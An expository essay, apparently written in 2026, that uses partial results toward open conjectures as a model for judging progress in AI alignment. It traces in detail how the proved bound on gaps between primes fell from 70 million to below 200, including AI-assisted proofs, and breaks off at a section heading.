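# Partial results toward mathematical conjectures as a model for measuring progress in AI alignment

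## What counts as a partial result toward a conjecture?

A conjecture in mathematics is a precise statement that mathematicians believe to be true but have not proved. Some conjectures stay open for centuries, and in the meantime people prove weaker theorems in the same direction, called partial results. Although the conjecture itself is either proved or unproved, a partial result often includes a number that measures how much weaker it is than the conjecture, so people can check whether a new result improves on an earlier one.

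AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, seem to be in a similar position. They often report progress as the share of the gap between a baseline and a target that a method has closed, say 80%. If people want a system they can rely on without reservation, it matters a great deal whether the remaining 20% is more of the same work or a different problem altogether. Alignment research is too young to offer much evidence on this. Mathematicians have tracked numerical progress toward all-or-nothing goals for far longer, and in a fair number of cases they know the outcome.

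### Bounds and endpoints

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. To attach a number to it, list the primes in order and look at the gaps between neighbours. Some gaps may occur only finitely often, while others keep coming back. Call the smallest gap that keeps coming back $H_1$. In symbols, with $p_n$ for the $n$th prime,

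$$H_1 = \liminf_{n\to\infty}\,(p_{n+1}-p_n).$$

The twin prime conjecture is then equivalent to $H_1 = 2$, as MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* explains.

A theorem is a proved statement, and a bound is a theorem that some quantity is at most (or at least) a given value. For example, the bound $H_1 \le 246$, proved in 2014, means that at least one of the 123 even gaps 2, 4, 6, …, 246 between consecutive primes occurs infinitely often, though it doesn't identify which one. The endpoint is the value a bound must reach to imply the conjecture. Here the endpoint is 2, although proving $H_1 \le 3$ would also be enough, since every gap after the first one (between 2 and 3) is even. The best bound was 70,000,000 in 2013 and fell below 200 in 2026, and the conjecture is still open.

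### The kinds of partial result

Three more conjectures help show that partial results can take forms other than a bound on prime gaps. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number larger than 2 is the sum of two primes. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 5, for example, gives 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The union-closed sets conjecture, usually credited to Péter Frankl in 1979, is about finite collections of sets in which the union of any two members is also a member. The conjecture is that some element lies in at least half of the sets in any such collection, except the one that holds only the empty set. In the collection {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, for instance, the element 1 lies in two of the three sets.

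With these in hand, the kinds are:

- A weaker constant: a theorem of the same form as the conjecture, with a worse number in it. Justin Gilmer proved in 2022 that some element of a union-closed collection lies in at least 1% of the sets, and *An improved lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture* (2022) raised this to about 38.2%, where 50% would be the conjecture.
- A weaker exponent: a theorem that counts something as a power of $x$, with a worse power than the conjecture would give. Krasikov and Lagarias proved that at least a constant times $x^{0.84}$ of the numbers up to $x$ reach 1 under the Collatz procedure, once $x$ is large.
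- A proportion of cases: a proof for some fixed share of all the cases. Lech Mazur proved in September 2026 that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1. The website ProofAtlas carries the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.
- All cases but a thin exceptional set: a proof for so many cases that the share left over shrinks to zero. Tao (2019), in *Almost all orbits of the Collatz map attain almost bounded values*, proved that almost every starting number eventually falls to a value that is tiny compared with where it began.
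- A finite check: a computation that confirms the conjecture case by case up to some limit. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to $4 \times 10^{18}$.
- A restricted family: a full proof, but only for objects with some extra property. Karpas proved the union-closed conjecture for collections that contain roughly half or more of all the possible sets, a result that Cambie (2022), in *Better bounds for the union-closed sets conjecture using the entropy approach*, recounts.
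- A conditional result: a theorem that rests on another statement nobody has proved. If one assumes the generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which concerns how evenly primes (and some related sequences) spread over the possible remainders on division, then $H_1 \le 6$.

These kinds differ in how they relate to an endpoint, and for some of them the idea of an endpoint barely applies. The exponent 0.84 for Collatz guarantees only a share of the numbers that shrinks toward zero. A count of $x^{0.84}$ is about one in 760 of the numbers up to $10^{18}$, and one in $10^{16}$ of those up to $10^{100}$. Mazur's fixed fraction is a much stronger statement. It already has the exponent 1, the largest possible, but the Collatz conjecture is still open because a positive fraction of the numbers is not all of them. *Empirical verification of a new generalisation of Goldbach's conjecture* (2023) cites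 a theorem of Lu that at most a constant times $x^{0.879}$ of the even numbers up to $x$ are not a sum of two primes. Even if that exponent were lowered to 0, a handful of exceptions could remain, and one is enough to make Goldbach's conjecture false.

"Almost every" has an exact meaning in Tao's theorem. Write $\mathrm{Col}_{\min}(N)$ for the smallest value that the procedure reaches from $N$. The conjecture is that this is 1 for every $N$. In the 1970s Terras and Everett independently showed that it is less than $N$ for almost all $N$. Allouche improved this to less than $N^{\theta}$ for any fixed $\theta$ above about 0.869, and Korec to any $\theta$ above about 0.7924. Tao then replaced the power of $N$ with any function that tends to infinity, however slowly, such as $\log\log\log\log\log N$. The exceptions form a set of logarithmic density zero, which means that if each number $N$ has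 weight $1/N$, the exceptions' share of the total weight up to $x$ goes to zero as $x$ grows. Such a set can still be infinite, as the perfect squares are. Mazur has since obtained a result of this type with ordinary counting, where every number has the same weight, according to *Coalescence of orbits, natural density of invariant sets and primes* (2026).

Checking finitely many cases seems the weakest kind of partial result, since it leaves infinitely many untouched. The limit for Goldbach's conjecture has not moved lately, and *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still treats $4 \times 10^{18}$ as the benchmark. Such a check is useful mostly because it can be combined with other theorems. If subtracting a slightly smaller prime from an odd number $n$ leaves an even number within the checked range, that even number is a sum of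 two primes, so $n$ is a sum of three. Ramaré and Saouter had proved that primes are close enough together for this, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues could conclude that every odd number above 5 and up to $8.37 \times 10^{26}$ is a sum of three primes, a range about two hundred million times longer than the one they searched.

The same trick can in principle turn a thin-exceptional-set theorem into a proportion. Tao showed that his result is equivalent to the claim that, for any small share $\delta$, there is a constant $C_\delta$ such that all but a share $\delta$ of starting numbers get down to $C_\delta$ or below. If someone could make $C_\delta$ explicit for even one $\delta$ less than 1, and computers had checked every number up to it, this would prove that all but a share $\delta$ of starting numbers reach 1. Tao credits the observation to Ben Green. Computers had checked the Collatz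 conjecture up to $2^{68}$, or about $2.95 \times 10^{20}$, by the time of Tao's paper.

Unlike most partial results, a conditional result can improve without further work on it, because someone may prove its assumption. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers verified the proof within about a day. Every theorem that had assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer needs that assumption. The proof also covers the analogous statement for a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) specifies that it covers only that family. A theorem that needs the hypothesis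 for other L-functions is therefore still conditional. So is $H_1 \le 6$, which relies on the generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, because that conjecture is not known to follow from what was proved.

### Two points of logic

A proved bound is never lost, so $H_1 \le 246$ will remain a theorem, and a later proof that $H_1 \le 300$ would be correct but would not change the record. If somebody finds an error in a proof, then that proof never established the bound. A conjecture, however, can turn out to be false. Along with proving the 1% bound, Gilmer proposed a conjecture that would have implied the full union-closed conjecture. *An improved lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture* raised the constant to 38.2% and disproved Gilmer's proposal, but the 1% bound remained true.

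The best known bound can only improve, so a chart of it over the years will always slope toward the conjecture or lie flat. The slope alone is therefore weak evidence that a proof is on its way.

Second, no improvement short of the endpoint implies the conjecture. Even if someone proved $H_1 \le 4$, twin primes could still run out while pairs of consecutive primes with gap 4, such as 7 and 11, go on forever. A union-closed theorem with 49.9% in place of 50% would also leave room for a counterexample. Endless improvements wouldn't be enough by themselves either, because a constant can rise every year and never pass 0.4.

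In the Collatz problem, the last step may contain nearly all of the difficulty. Tao's theorem shows that almost every starting number gets down to a bound that grows as slowly as one likes. The natural next step is to replace that bound with a single constant $C$, which Tao expects to be almost as hard as proving the full conjecture. Suppose one sequence always stayed above $C$, perhaps because it entered a loop of large numbers. If Collatz sequences behave as randomly as they seem to, a positive share of all starting numbers would eventually join that sequence and stay above $C$ with it. Proving the statement for almost all numbers would therefore more or less require showing that no such sequence exists.

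### Method limits and barriers

A method limit is the best value that a given technique can reach, however well anyone optimises it. Gilmer's argument for union-closed collections is simple enough to show where its limit comes from. Suppose we draw two sets $A$ and $B$ from the collection, independently and uniformly at random. Their union is also in the collection, so its entropy, a measure of unpredictability, cannot exceed that of $A$, because a uniform draw has the most entropy possible. Suppose also that every element lies in only a fraction $p$ of the sets. A given element is then in $A$ with probability $p$ and in the union with probability $2p - p^2$. When $p$ is small, the second probability is closer to one half, so the element's presence is harder to predict in the union than in $A$. Summing over all the elements, with some care about how they depend on each other, gives the union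 more entropy than $A$, which is a contradiction. Some element must therefore lie in more than a fraction $p$ of the sets.

The contradiction survives as long as $2p - p^2 < 1 - p$. It disappears at

$$p = \frac{3-\sqrt{5}}{2} \approx 0.382,$$

where the union contains the element with probability 0.618, exactly as far from one half as 0.382 is. Gilmer's original 0.01 came from a rough estimate at one step. A sharp estimate gives 0.382, and after that there is nothing left to sharpen.

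A limit on one method does not rule out progress by another. Will Sawin suggested drawing $A$ and $B$ so that they depend on each other, and Cambie worked out how much this improves the constant and why the direct version of the idea could not improve it much. *Note on the union-closed sets conjecture and Reimer's average set size theorem* (2024) gives the best constant at that time as about 0.38271, due to Liu. That is less than a thousandth above the old limit and more than a tenth below the conjectured value.

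A barrier is a proof, or at least a strong argument, that a whole class of techniques cannot prove the full conjecture. The union-closed problem has a small one. *Approximate union closed conjecture* (2022) considers collections that contain the union of nearly all, but not necessarily all, pairs of their sets, and proves that 0.382 is the best possible constant for them. Any argument that works equally well for such collections therefore cannot prove a constant above 0.382.

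The best-known barrier in the study of primes concerns sieves, which estimate how many primes a set contains by weighting numbers according to their small divisors. Ordinary sieves cannot tell numbers with an even count of prime factors from numbers with an odd count, a limitation called the parity barrier. Su Weijie, the OpenAI researcher who lowered the prime-gap bound to 186 with the help of an AI model, told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that even the conditional bound of 6 is close to the limit of what sieves can do. Lowering the bound from 6 to 2 runs into the parity barrier, which Su described as a structural difficulty that finer numerical optimisation alone cannot be expected to solve.

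## How did the bound on prime gaps fall from 70 million to below 200?

Every proved bound on $H_1$, from 70,000,000 down, comes from the GPY method, which Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım introduced in 2005. The method shows that two primes lie close together without identifying them. It has several parts that researchers can improve separately, and most later papers replaced or tuned only one or two of them.

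### From a set of shifts to a bound

The GPY method starts with a short list of shifts, such as {0, 2, 6}, and adds the same number $n$ to each. With $n = 5$ this gives 5, 7 and 11, and with $n = 11$ it gives 11, 13 and 17, all of them prime. Nobody can prove that all three numbers are prime for infinitely many $n$, but the method only needs at least two of them to be. There would then be infinitely many pairs of primes at most 6 apart, so $H_1 \le 6$ would follow. For a general list, the bound is its width, the largest shift minus the smallest.

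The shifts must be chosen so that no prime always divides at least one of the resulting numbers. For example, one of $n$, $n+2$ and $n+4$ is always a multiple of 3, because the shifts 0, 2 and 4 leave all three possible remainders on division by 3. The three numbers are therefore all prime only when they are 3, 5 and 7. The shifts 0, 2 and 6 leave only the remainders 0 and 2, so we can choose $n$ so that 3 divides none of $n$, $n+2$ and $n+6$. A list of shifts is an admissible tuple if, for every prime $p$, the shifts miss at least one remainder modulo $p$. Since $k$ shifts leave at most $k$ different remainders, only primes up to $k$ need to be checked.

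Admissible tuples of any length are easy to write down. The first $k$ primes greater than $k$ form one, because no prime up to $k$ divides any of them, which leaves the remainder 0 free. For $k = 3$ these are 5, 7 and 11, which is {0, 2, 6} shifted by 5. Finding the narrowest tuple of a given length is harder, but computers have solved this for the lengths that now matter for $H_1$. The narrowest tuple of 50 shifts has width 246, and the narrowest of 40 has width 186. Lowering the bound on $H_1$ therefore means proving the two-primes claim for shorter tuples.

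To prove that claim, give every $n$ between $x$ and $2x$ a weight $w(n)$ that is never negative, and consider the sum

$$\sum_{x \le n \le 2x} w(n)\,\bigl(\text{number of primes among } n+h_1,\dots,n+h_k \;-\; 1\bigr).$$

If no $n$ in the range gave two primes, every term would be zero or negative. A positive sum therefore guarantees an $n$ that gives at least two primes, and if the sum is positive for arbitrarily large $x$, there are infinitely many such $n$. The sum is positive exactly when the $k$ shifted numbers include more than one prime on average, where $n$ is drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight.

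Equal weights are no use. About one number in $\log x$ is prime near $x$, so around $10^{100}$ a tuple of 50 shifts contains about 0.22 primes on average, and the figure sinks toward zero as $x$ grows. The weight has to favour those $n$ whose shifted numbers have few small divisors, and this is the job of the sieve. In all the work described here the weight has the form

$$w(n) = \Bigl(\sum_{d_1 \mid n+h_1,\;\dots,\;d_k \mid n+h_k} \lambda_{d_1,\dots,d_k}\Bigr)^2,$$

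which runs over ways of picking one divisor from each shifted number. The square keeps the weight from going negative. The author of a proof is free to choose the coefficients $\lambda$, except that the divisors may not be too large.

Ideally, the weight would be zero unless all the shifted numbers were prime, but the parity barrier prevents this even for two shifts. In practice, people use a weight that raises the average number of primes among the shifted numbers to a little above 1.

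### Why the level of distribution decides the length of the tuple

The size limit on the divisors comes from what mathematicians can prove about primes and remainders. Expanding the square produces terms that each involve two choices of divisors, and evaluating such a term requires counting primes with a given remainder. Suppose the shifts are 0 and 2, and the term covers each $n$ where $n$ is prime and 7 divides $n+2$. These are the primes that leave remainder 5 when divided by 7. Primes other than 7 can leave any of six remainders, so about a sixth of all primes should leave remainder 5.

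This even spread is easy to justify for small moduli (the modulus is the number one divides by) and very hard for large ones. The level of distribution says how far it goes. Write $\pi(x)$ for the number of primes up to $x$, $\pi(x;q,a)$ for the number of those that leave remainder $a$ modulo $q$, and $\varphi(q)$ for the number of remainders that share no factor with $q$. The primes have level of distribution $\theta$ if, for every fixed power $A$, there is a constant $C_A$ with

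$$\sum_{q \le x^\theta}\; \max_{a}\;\Bigl|\pi(x;q,a) - \frac{\pi(x)}{\varphi(q)}\Bigr| \;\le\; C_A\,\frac{x}{(\log x)^A},$$

where $a$ runs over the remainders that share no factor with $q$. Individual moduli may behave badly as long as the total error is small. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, from the 1960s, gives every level below 1/2.

Since a modulus combines the divisors from two copies of the sum, each copy can use divisors whose product is at most about $x^{\theta/2}$, or $x^{1/4}$ at level 1/2. Larger divisors make the weight more selective, which raises the average number of primes per shift. Fewer shifts are then needed for the average total to exceed 1.

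The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which also covers Dirichlet L-functions, doesn't raise this level. It gives an error of roughly $\sqrt{x}$ for each modulus separately, and the sum of these errors over all moduli up to $x^\theta$ stays below $x$ only for $\theta$ below 1/2, the range Bombieri and Vinogradov had already covered.

### How Zhang got a finite bound

Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım used weights whose coefficients depend only on the product $d_1 d_2 \cdots d_k$. With these weights, the average number of primes rises toward $2\theta$ as the tuple gets longer but never reaches it. When the level of distribution $\theta$ is 1/2, this limit is exactly 1, so the argument fails for every tuple, though by a margin that shrinks toward zero as the tuple gets longer. As Charton, Hong and colleagues recount in *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, any level above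 1/2 would have been enough to make $H_1$ finite.

The three did prove that gaps smaller than any fixed fraction of the average gap, such as a thousandth, occur infinitely often. But the average gap near a prime $p$ is about $\log p$, which grows without limit, so this result gives no fixed bound.

Yitang Zhang got past 1/2 in 2013 by considering only smooth moduli, which are numbers whose prime factors are all small. Zhang proved that the primes are evenly spread, on average, for these moduli up to about $x^{1/2 + 1/584}$. The proof depends on splitting each modulus into factors of prescribed sizes, which is possible because a product of many small primes has a divisor close to any size one likes. The sieve still works, with some loss, when its divisors are restricted to smooth numbers.

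The new level moved the ceiling from 1 to about 1.0034. Getting the average so close to its ceiling takes a very long tuple, so Zhang used one with 3,500,000 shifts. The first 3,500,000 primes above 3,500,000 form an admissible tuple with a width under 70,000,000, which gave the bound. The bound was the first finite one ever proved, and Zhang made little effort to minimize it.

Within weeks, Pintz (2013), in *A note on bounded gaps between primes*, reduced the tuple to 181,000 shifts and the bound from 70 million to 2,530,338. The abstract also gives a bound of 2,326,476, using a narrower tuple that Andrew Sutherland had found. Both bounds use the same theorem about primes, so the whole difference comes from a better search for tuples.

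The Polymath8 project, an open online collaboration that Terence Tao organised, then worked through every part of Zhang's argument. Its first phase, Polymath8a, raised the level for smooth moduli (and some others that split nearly as well) to $1/2 + 7/300$. This lifted the ceiling to about 1.047, some fourteen times as far above 1 as Zhang's. Together with better weights, this reduced the number of shifts needed to 632 and the bound to 4,680. The new estimates took substantial mathematical work, but the proof still followed Zhang's plan, and in that sense the fall from 70,000,000 to 4,680, a factor of about 15,000, was optimisation.

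### How Maynard changed the weights

In November 2013 James Maynard lowered the bound to 600 without using Zhang's estimates. Tao independently found a similar method around the same time, with slightly weaker numbers. The new idea was to let the coefficients depend on each of the divisors $d_1, \dots, d_k$ separately, whereas GPY had used only their product.

Maynard derived the coefficients from a function $F(t_1,\dots,t_k)$, where $t_i$ measures the size of $d_i$ on a logarithmic scale. The scale is such that $t_1 + \dots + t_k = 1$ when the divisors together reach the size limit, and $F$ is zero beyond that. Two integrals then decide everything:

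$$I(F) = \int F^2\,dt_1\cdots dt_k, \qquad J(F) = \int \Bigl(\int F\,dt_k\Bigr)^2 dt_1\cdots dt_{k-1}.$$

$I$ measures the total weight, and $J$ measures the part of it that falls on those $n$ for which $n+h_k$ is prime. A prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, and the prime itself is above the size limit, so $d_k$ has to be 1. In the formula this amounts to integrating over $t_k$. If $F$ treats all the shifts alike, the average number of primes in the tuple is

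$$\frac{\theta}{2}\cdot\frac{k\,J(F)}{I(F)}.$$

Let $M_k$ denote the largest value that $kJ/I$ can take (strictly, its supremum). With $\theta$ just below 1/2, the best average is just below $M_k/4$. Finding a $k$ with $M_k > 4$ is therefore enough to prove that two of the numbers are prime.

The simplest choice is to set $F$ equal to 1 everywhere up to the size limit, which makes $kJ/I$ equal to $2k/(k+1)$. This is below 2 for every $k$, so the average never reaches one half. Functions of the sum $t_1+\dots+t_k$ alone, which correspond to the GPY weights, give ratios close to 4 but always below it. If $F$ can depend on the coordinates separately, the ratio can grow without bound as $k$ increases. Lewulis (2026) proves in *Clusters of primes revisited* that $M_k$ is at least $\log k - 0.2736$, up to an error that vanishes as $k$ grows.

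The product of the terms $1/(1+at_i)$, with $a$ around $k \log k$, does this well. It is largest when all the divisors are small, but it falls off slowly enough that a few large ones can still count. Lewulis took the idea from a function Maynard chose. For 54 shifts, the product alone gives 3.964, and multiplying it by a well-chosen degree-4 polynomial in the sum of the coordinates raises this to 4.007.

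Since $M_k$ grows without limit, any positive level of distribution makes $H_1$ finite if the tuple is long enough, so getting beyond 1/2 was unnecessary for this purpose. Maynard showed that $M_{105} > 4$, and the narrowest admissible tuple of 105 shifts has width 600, so $H_1 \le 600$. The same weights can also produce more than two primes, which Zhang's proof could not do. An average above 2 forces three primes into the tuple, an average above 3 forces four, and so on. Maynard could therefore prove that any given number of primes occur infinitely often within some bounded distance of each other.

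### From 600 to 246

The second phase of the Polymath project, Polymath8b, used Maynard's weights and began by looking for better functions $F$. It computed lower bounds for $M_k$ of 3.936 for 50 shifts, 3.986 for 53 and 4.002 for 54. The last of these corresponds to an average of about 1.0006 primes, which is enough, and the narrowest tuple of 54 shifts has width 270. The reduction from 105 shifts to 54 came from solving the same optimisation problem more accurately, without any new result about the distribution of primes.

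To get from 54 to 50 they used a small new idea, which later authors call the epsilon trick. Write $A$ for the sum inside the square, so that the weight is $A^2$. For any other number $B$,

$$A^2 = 2AB - B^2 + (A-B)^2 \;\ge\; 2AB - B^2.$$

Let $B$ be an approximation to $A$ that uses only smaller divisors. Since $(A-B)^2 \ge 0$, we have $A^2 \ge 2AB - B^2$, so a lower bound for the weight on primes requires estimates only for $AB$ and $B^2$. If the divisors in $A$ go up to $x^{(1+\varepsilon)/4}$ and those in $B$ up to $x^{(1-\varepsilon)/4}$, the moduli from $AB$ go up to $x^{1/2}$, where the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem just about applies. The square $A^2$ appears only in the total weight, which involves counting whole numbers instead of primes, and this is easy for much larger moduli. The weight can therefore use larger divisors than the level of distribution would seem to permit, although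 dropping $(A-B)^2$ weakens the lower bound.

With this trick 50 shifts were enough, and in 2014 the bound reached 246, where it stayed for twelve years. One reason is that Polymath had left little to gain from better functions. When Lewulis tried the quite different family based on reciprocals, the value for 50 shifts rose only from 3.936 to 3.937. Groups of three primes left far more room for improvement, because their tuples have thousands of shifts and Polymath's polynomials work less well at that length. Polymath had shown that three primes occur within a distance of 398,130 infinitely often, and Lewulis lowered this distance to 31,140, largely by choosing $F$ better.

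Polymath also tried the other obvious route, which was to put back Zhang's estimates, since they go beyond level 1/2. According to *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann 2026), for three or more primes the gain from the higher level outweighed the loss from restricting to smooth moduli, but for two primes the loss was greater.

### What changed in 2026

Stadlmann devised a weight that uses all the divisors that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem can handle, smooth or not, and adds a thin layer of larger ones. In this layer, the product of the divisors is somewhat above $x^{1/4}$, and the weight includes a combination of divisors only if the large ones have a limited total size. A modulus that involves the layer may then exceed $x^{1/2}$, but much of it consists of small prime factors, which one can group into divisors of the required sizes.

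When a combination from the layer is paired with an ordinary one, the resulting modulus may still have a prime factor as large as $x^{1/4}$. Neither Polymath's estimates nor Stadlmann's earlier ones applied to such moduli, so she proved versions with weaker conditions on the modulus. In places, she also replaced the primes with a minorant, a function that is at most 1 on primes and at most 0 on other numbers, and whose distribution is easier to control.

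The other difficulty was integrating polynomials in 49 variables over an irregular region. Standard software took ten minutes or more for 10 variables, and the time appeared to grow exponentially. Stadlmann found recursions that turn the integrals into multiplications of large matrices, but the computation could still take days and used a lot of memory.

Stadlmann obtained $H_1 \le 240$ using 49 shifts, one fewer than the 50 that give 246, so this is the smallest improvement possible. But she used polynomials of degree at most 21, while Polymath had needed degree up to 27 for 246. She presented the bound as a proof of concept and expected the same method to go further with more computing. Lewulis notes that Hanxin Zhang also reported 240 in a concurrent preprint.

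A team at the company Axiom Math confirmed her expectation almost at once. Charton and colleagues reached 212, with 45 shifts, and they describe the work as an optimisation of her method and credit her with the analytic ideas. They ran large numerical searches on a computing cluster to choose the many parameters, and they tightened the argument in three places:

- Where her estimates require a modulus to have divisors in certain ranges, they kept the exact ranges instead of a simpler condition that implies them.
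- They checked these requirements over the whole range of possible moduli, whereas a check at the worst case alone would have forced more cautious parameters.
- They treated moduli very close to $x^{1/2}$ in separate size ranges, so that no modulus falls between the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem and the newer estimates.

After a change of scale, their ratio has to exceed 4, as Maynard's did, and it comes to 4.00438.

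OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* gives a proof of 186, with 40 shifts, produced by the company's model GPT-6 Astra. The proof also enlarges the set of divisors, but it uses a weaker property than smoothness, called dense divisibility. A number is densely divisible if it has a divisor near every size up to its own. The divisors of 30 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30, and none is more than twice the one before. The divisors of 46 are 1, 2, 23 and 46, with none between 2 and 23. A number can be densely divisible even if it has a fairly large prime factor, provided its smaller factors fill in the sizes below. Some of the estimates from Polymath8a hold for such numbers, but the strongest ones that the proof uses need triple dense divisibility, in which the divisors themselves must split further in a controlled way.

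Polymath had pointed out in 2014 that dense divisibility should allow more divisors into the sieve. It had also warned that the integrals would be hard to evaluate for around 50 shifts. The new step in the proof concerns the modulus $Q$, which is the least common multiple of a divisor product $D$ from one sum and a divisor product $E$ from the other. The sieve must restrict $D$ and $E$ separately, while the estimates need $Q$ to be triply densely divisible. A known criterion says that this holds if every prime factor $p$ of $Q$ that is not already small satisfies

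$$p^3 \le Y \cdot (\text{product of the prime factors of } Q \text{ below } p),$$

where $Y$ is the permitted spacing between divisors. The proof splits $p^3$ into two factors, and puts a condition on $D$ that controls one and a condition on $E$ that controls the other. The split can vary with $p$, and the authors could choose it to suit the numerical optimisation. Small primes in $D$ can then make up for a large prime in $E$, and the other way round.

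In the epsilon trick, the divisors in $A$ can now reach about $x^{0.2743}$ and those in $B$ about $x^{0.2499}$. The moduli from $B^2$ stay just below $x^{1/2}$, but those from $AB$ go up to $x^{0.5242}$, so the newer estimates are needed for the ones above $x^{1/2}$. The proof also recovers part of the square $(A-B)^2$ that Polymath discarded, using a second, slightly larger approximation to $A$ and a minorant of Stadlmann's that keeps all but about 2 in 100,000 of the primes.

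OpenAI released a Lean proof with the paper. The proof assumes numerical bounds on integrals, which a separate program verifies, and bounds on exponential sums (sums of numbers spread around the unit circle), which go back to Pierre Deligne's work in the 1970s. Deligne's theorems are long established, so these assumptions don't make the bound conditional in the way that $H_1 \le 6$ is.

The step to 186 is a smaller idea than Maynard's, but it is more than number-crunching. Su Weijie of OpenAI similarly described it to 韩 as a technical advance with real content inside an existing framework. The sieve is still Maynard's and most of the distribution estimates are Polymath's and Stadlmann's, but the way of making $D$ and $E$ compensate for each other is new.

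Two other bounds appeared in the same days. Su told 韩 that Anthropic announced 188 shortly after Axiom announced 212. The narrowest tuple of 41 shifts has width 188, so the proof presumably uses a tuple of that size. Lewulis's October list of preprints on $H_1$ includes none from Anthropic, so Anthropic's method is unclear. *Bounded Gaps Between Primes: An Upper Bound of 236* (Song and Yue, 2026) improved on 240, but the Cryptology ePrint Archive received it on 4 September, when 212 and 186 were already public.

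### The 182 manuscript and the present record

The lowest bound, 182, comes from *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (Sharifi, 2026), a 4 September manuscript that GPT-6 Astra wrote at the prompting of the mathematician Romyar Sharifi. The paper gives an argument for 39 shifts that takes into account each divisor's individual prime factors as well as its size. The argument relies on new distribution estimates proved in two companion papers.

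The function $F$ in this argument has 726 rational coefficients. The manuscript first evaluates it on a region that is slightly too large but easy to integrate over, where the crucial inequality holds with a surplus of about 0.000277. It then removes the part of $F$ that the distribution estimates don't cover, which reduces the surplus by at most 0.000211. About 0.000065 remains, and any positive surplus is enough.

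The margin is so thin that a small error in one of the estimates could undo the result. The manuscript's Lean proof verifies the step from the analytic estimates to the prime gap, but it takes numerical and finite-field statements as premises and doesn't cover one proposition about Fourier analysis. Lewulis doesn't include the manuscript among the October preprints. The bound of 186 therefore seems safer to cite as the record, with 182 as a further claim that still needs checking.

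Accounts of the September announcements disagree about their order, partly because the results became public some time after they were obtained. Su told 韩 that work with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra produced its first result, a bound of 240, on 15 August, followed soon afterwards by 188 and finally by 186. The OpenAI paper is dated 30 August, a day before Stadlmann's appeared. 韩 dates Su's public announcement to 4 September, but a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) already mentioned both 186 and 212 on the evening of 3 September, Universal Time. It was then the morning of 4 September in Beijing, which probably explains the difference. The table uses the dates on the papers where there are any.

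| Date | Authors | Tuple length | Bound on $H_1$ | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım | – | none | New idea: a weighted average over an admissible tuple |
| 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | New idea: a level above 1/2 for smooth moduli |
| June 2013 | Pintz | 181,000 | 2,530,338 | Optimisation of Zhang's argument |
| 2013 | Polymath8a | 632 | 4,680 | Optimisation, with stronger distribution estimates |
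| November 2013 | Maynard (and independently Tao) | 105 | 600 | New idea: weights that treat each shift's divisors separately |
| 2014 | Polymath8b | 50 | 246 | Optimisation of $F$, plus the epsilon trick |
| 30 August 2026 | OpenAI | 40 | 186 | New conditions that make combined moduli densely divisible |
| 31 August 2026 | Stadlmann | 49 | 240 | New idea: ordinary and partly smooth moduli in one weight |
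| 3 September 2026 | Charton and colleagues | 45 | 212 | Optimisation of Stadlmann's method |
| 3 September 2026 | Anthropic, as 韩 reports | 41 (inferred) | 188 | Unclear |
| 4 September 2026 | Sharifi with GPT-6 Astra | 39 | 182 (needs checking) | New distribution estimates and a finer description of divisors |

Other researchers have begun to build on the 2026 methods. In October Annanay Kapila applied the larger set of divisors from the 186 proof to groups of three primes. Lewulis gives the resulting distance as 20,370, down from the 31,140 achieved with a better function alone. The twin prime conjecture is still open, and all of these proofs for pairs of primes work by raising an average slightly above 1 for a tuple of about 40 shifts or more.

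## How can a line of improvement be known to stop short?

The bound on $H_1$ will probably keep falling. Su told Han that the record of 186 would not last long, but that does not imply that the same method can bring the bound below 100. Mathematicians have a strong argument that no method of this kind can lower the bound from 6 to 2, however much it improves before then.

### Selberg's example

Atle Selberg found the reason around 1950. The positive whole numbers can be split into two sets, depending on whether they have an even or odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Up to 100, the even set has 49 members (1, 4, 6, 9, 10, …) and the odd set has 51 (2, 3, 5, 7, 8, …). A prime has one prime factor, so all 25 primes up to 100 are in the odd set.

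A sieve works from counts of how many members of a set are multiples of each small number $d$. For large $x$, these counts are nearly the same for the two sets. The multiples of $d$ up to $x$ are the numbers $dm$ with $m$ up to $x/d$. For a fixed $d$, whether $dm$ has an even number of prime factors depends only on whether $m$ does. About half of all $m$ have an even number, so each set contains about $x/(2d)$ multiples of $d$.

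A sieve with only this input must give the same estimate for both sets. Any lower bound it gives for the number of primes must hold for the even set, which has none, so the bound cannot be positive. Any upper bound must hold for the odd set, where primes are twice as dense as in the whole numbers, so it is too high by a factor of at least 2 for an ordinary set of the same size. Better weights don't help, because the input doesn't capture how the two sets differ.

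The same trick applies to twin primes. If $n$ and $n+2$ are both prime, each has one prime factor, so their numbers of prime factors have the same parity. Removing every $n$ for which these parities match should leave about half of all $n$, and it leaves no twin primes. As far as anyone can tell, the remaining numbers are spread over the remainders modulo small numbers just as the full set is, and so are the primes among them. A sieve proof that the full set contains twin primes would then also apply to the thinned set, where the conclusion is false.

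This is not quite a theorem, because nobody has proved that the thinned set is spread so evenly. But mathematicians widely believe that it is, and a sieve proof of the twin prime conjecture would have to use some fact that is false for the thinned set.

### Why the conditional bounds stop at 6

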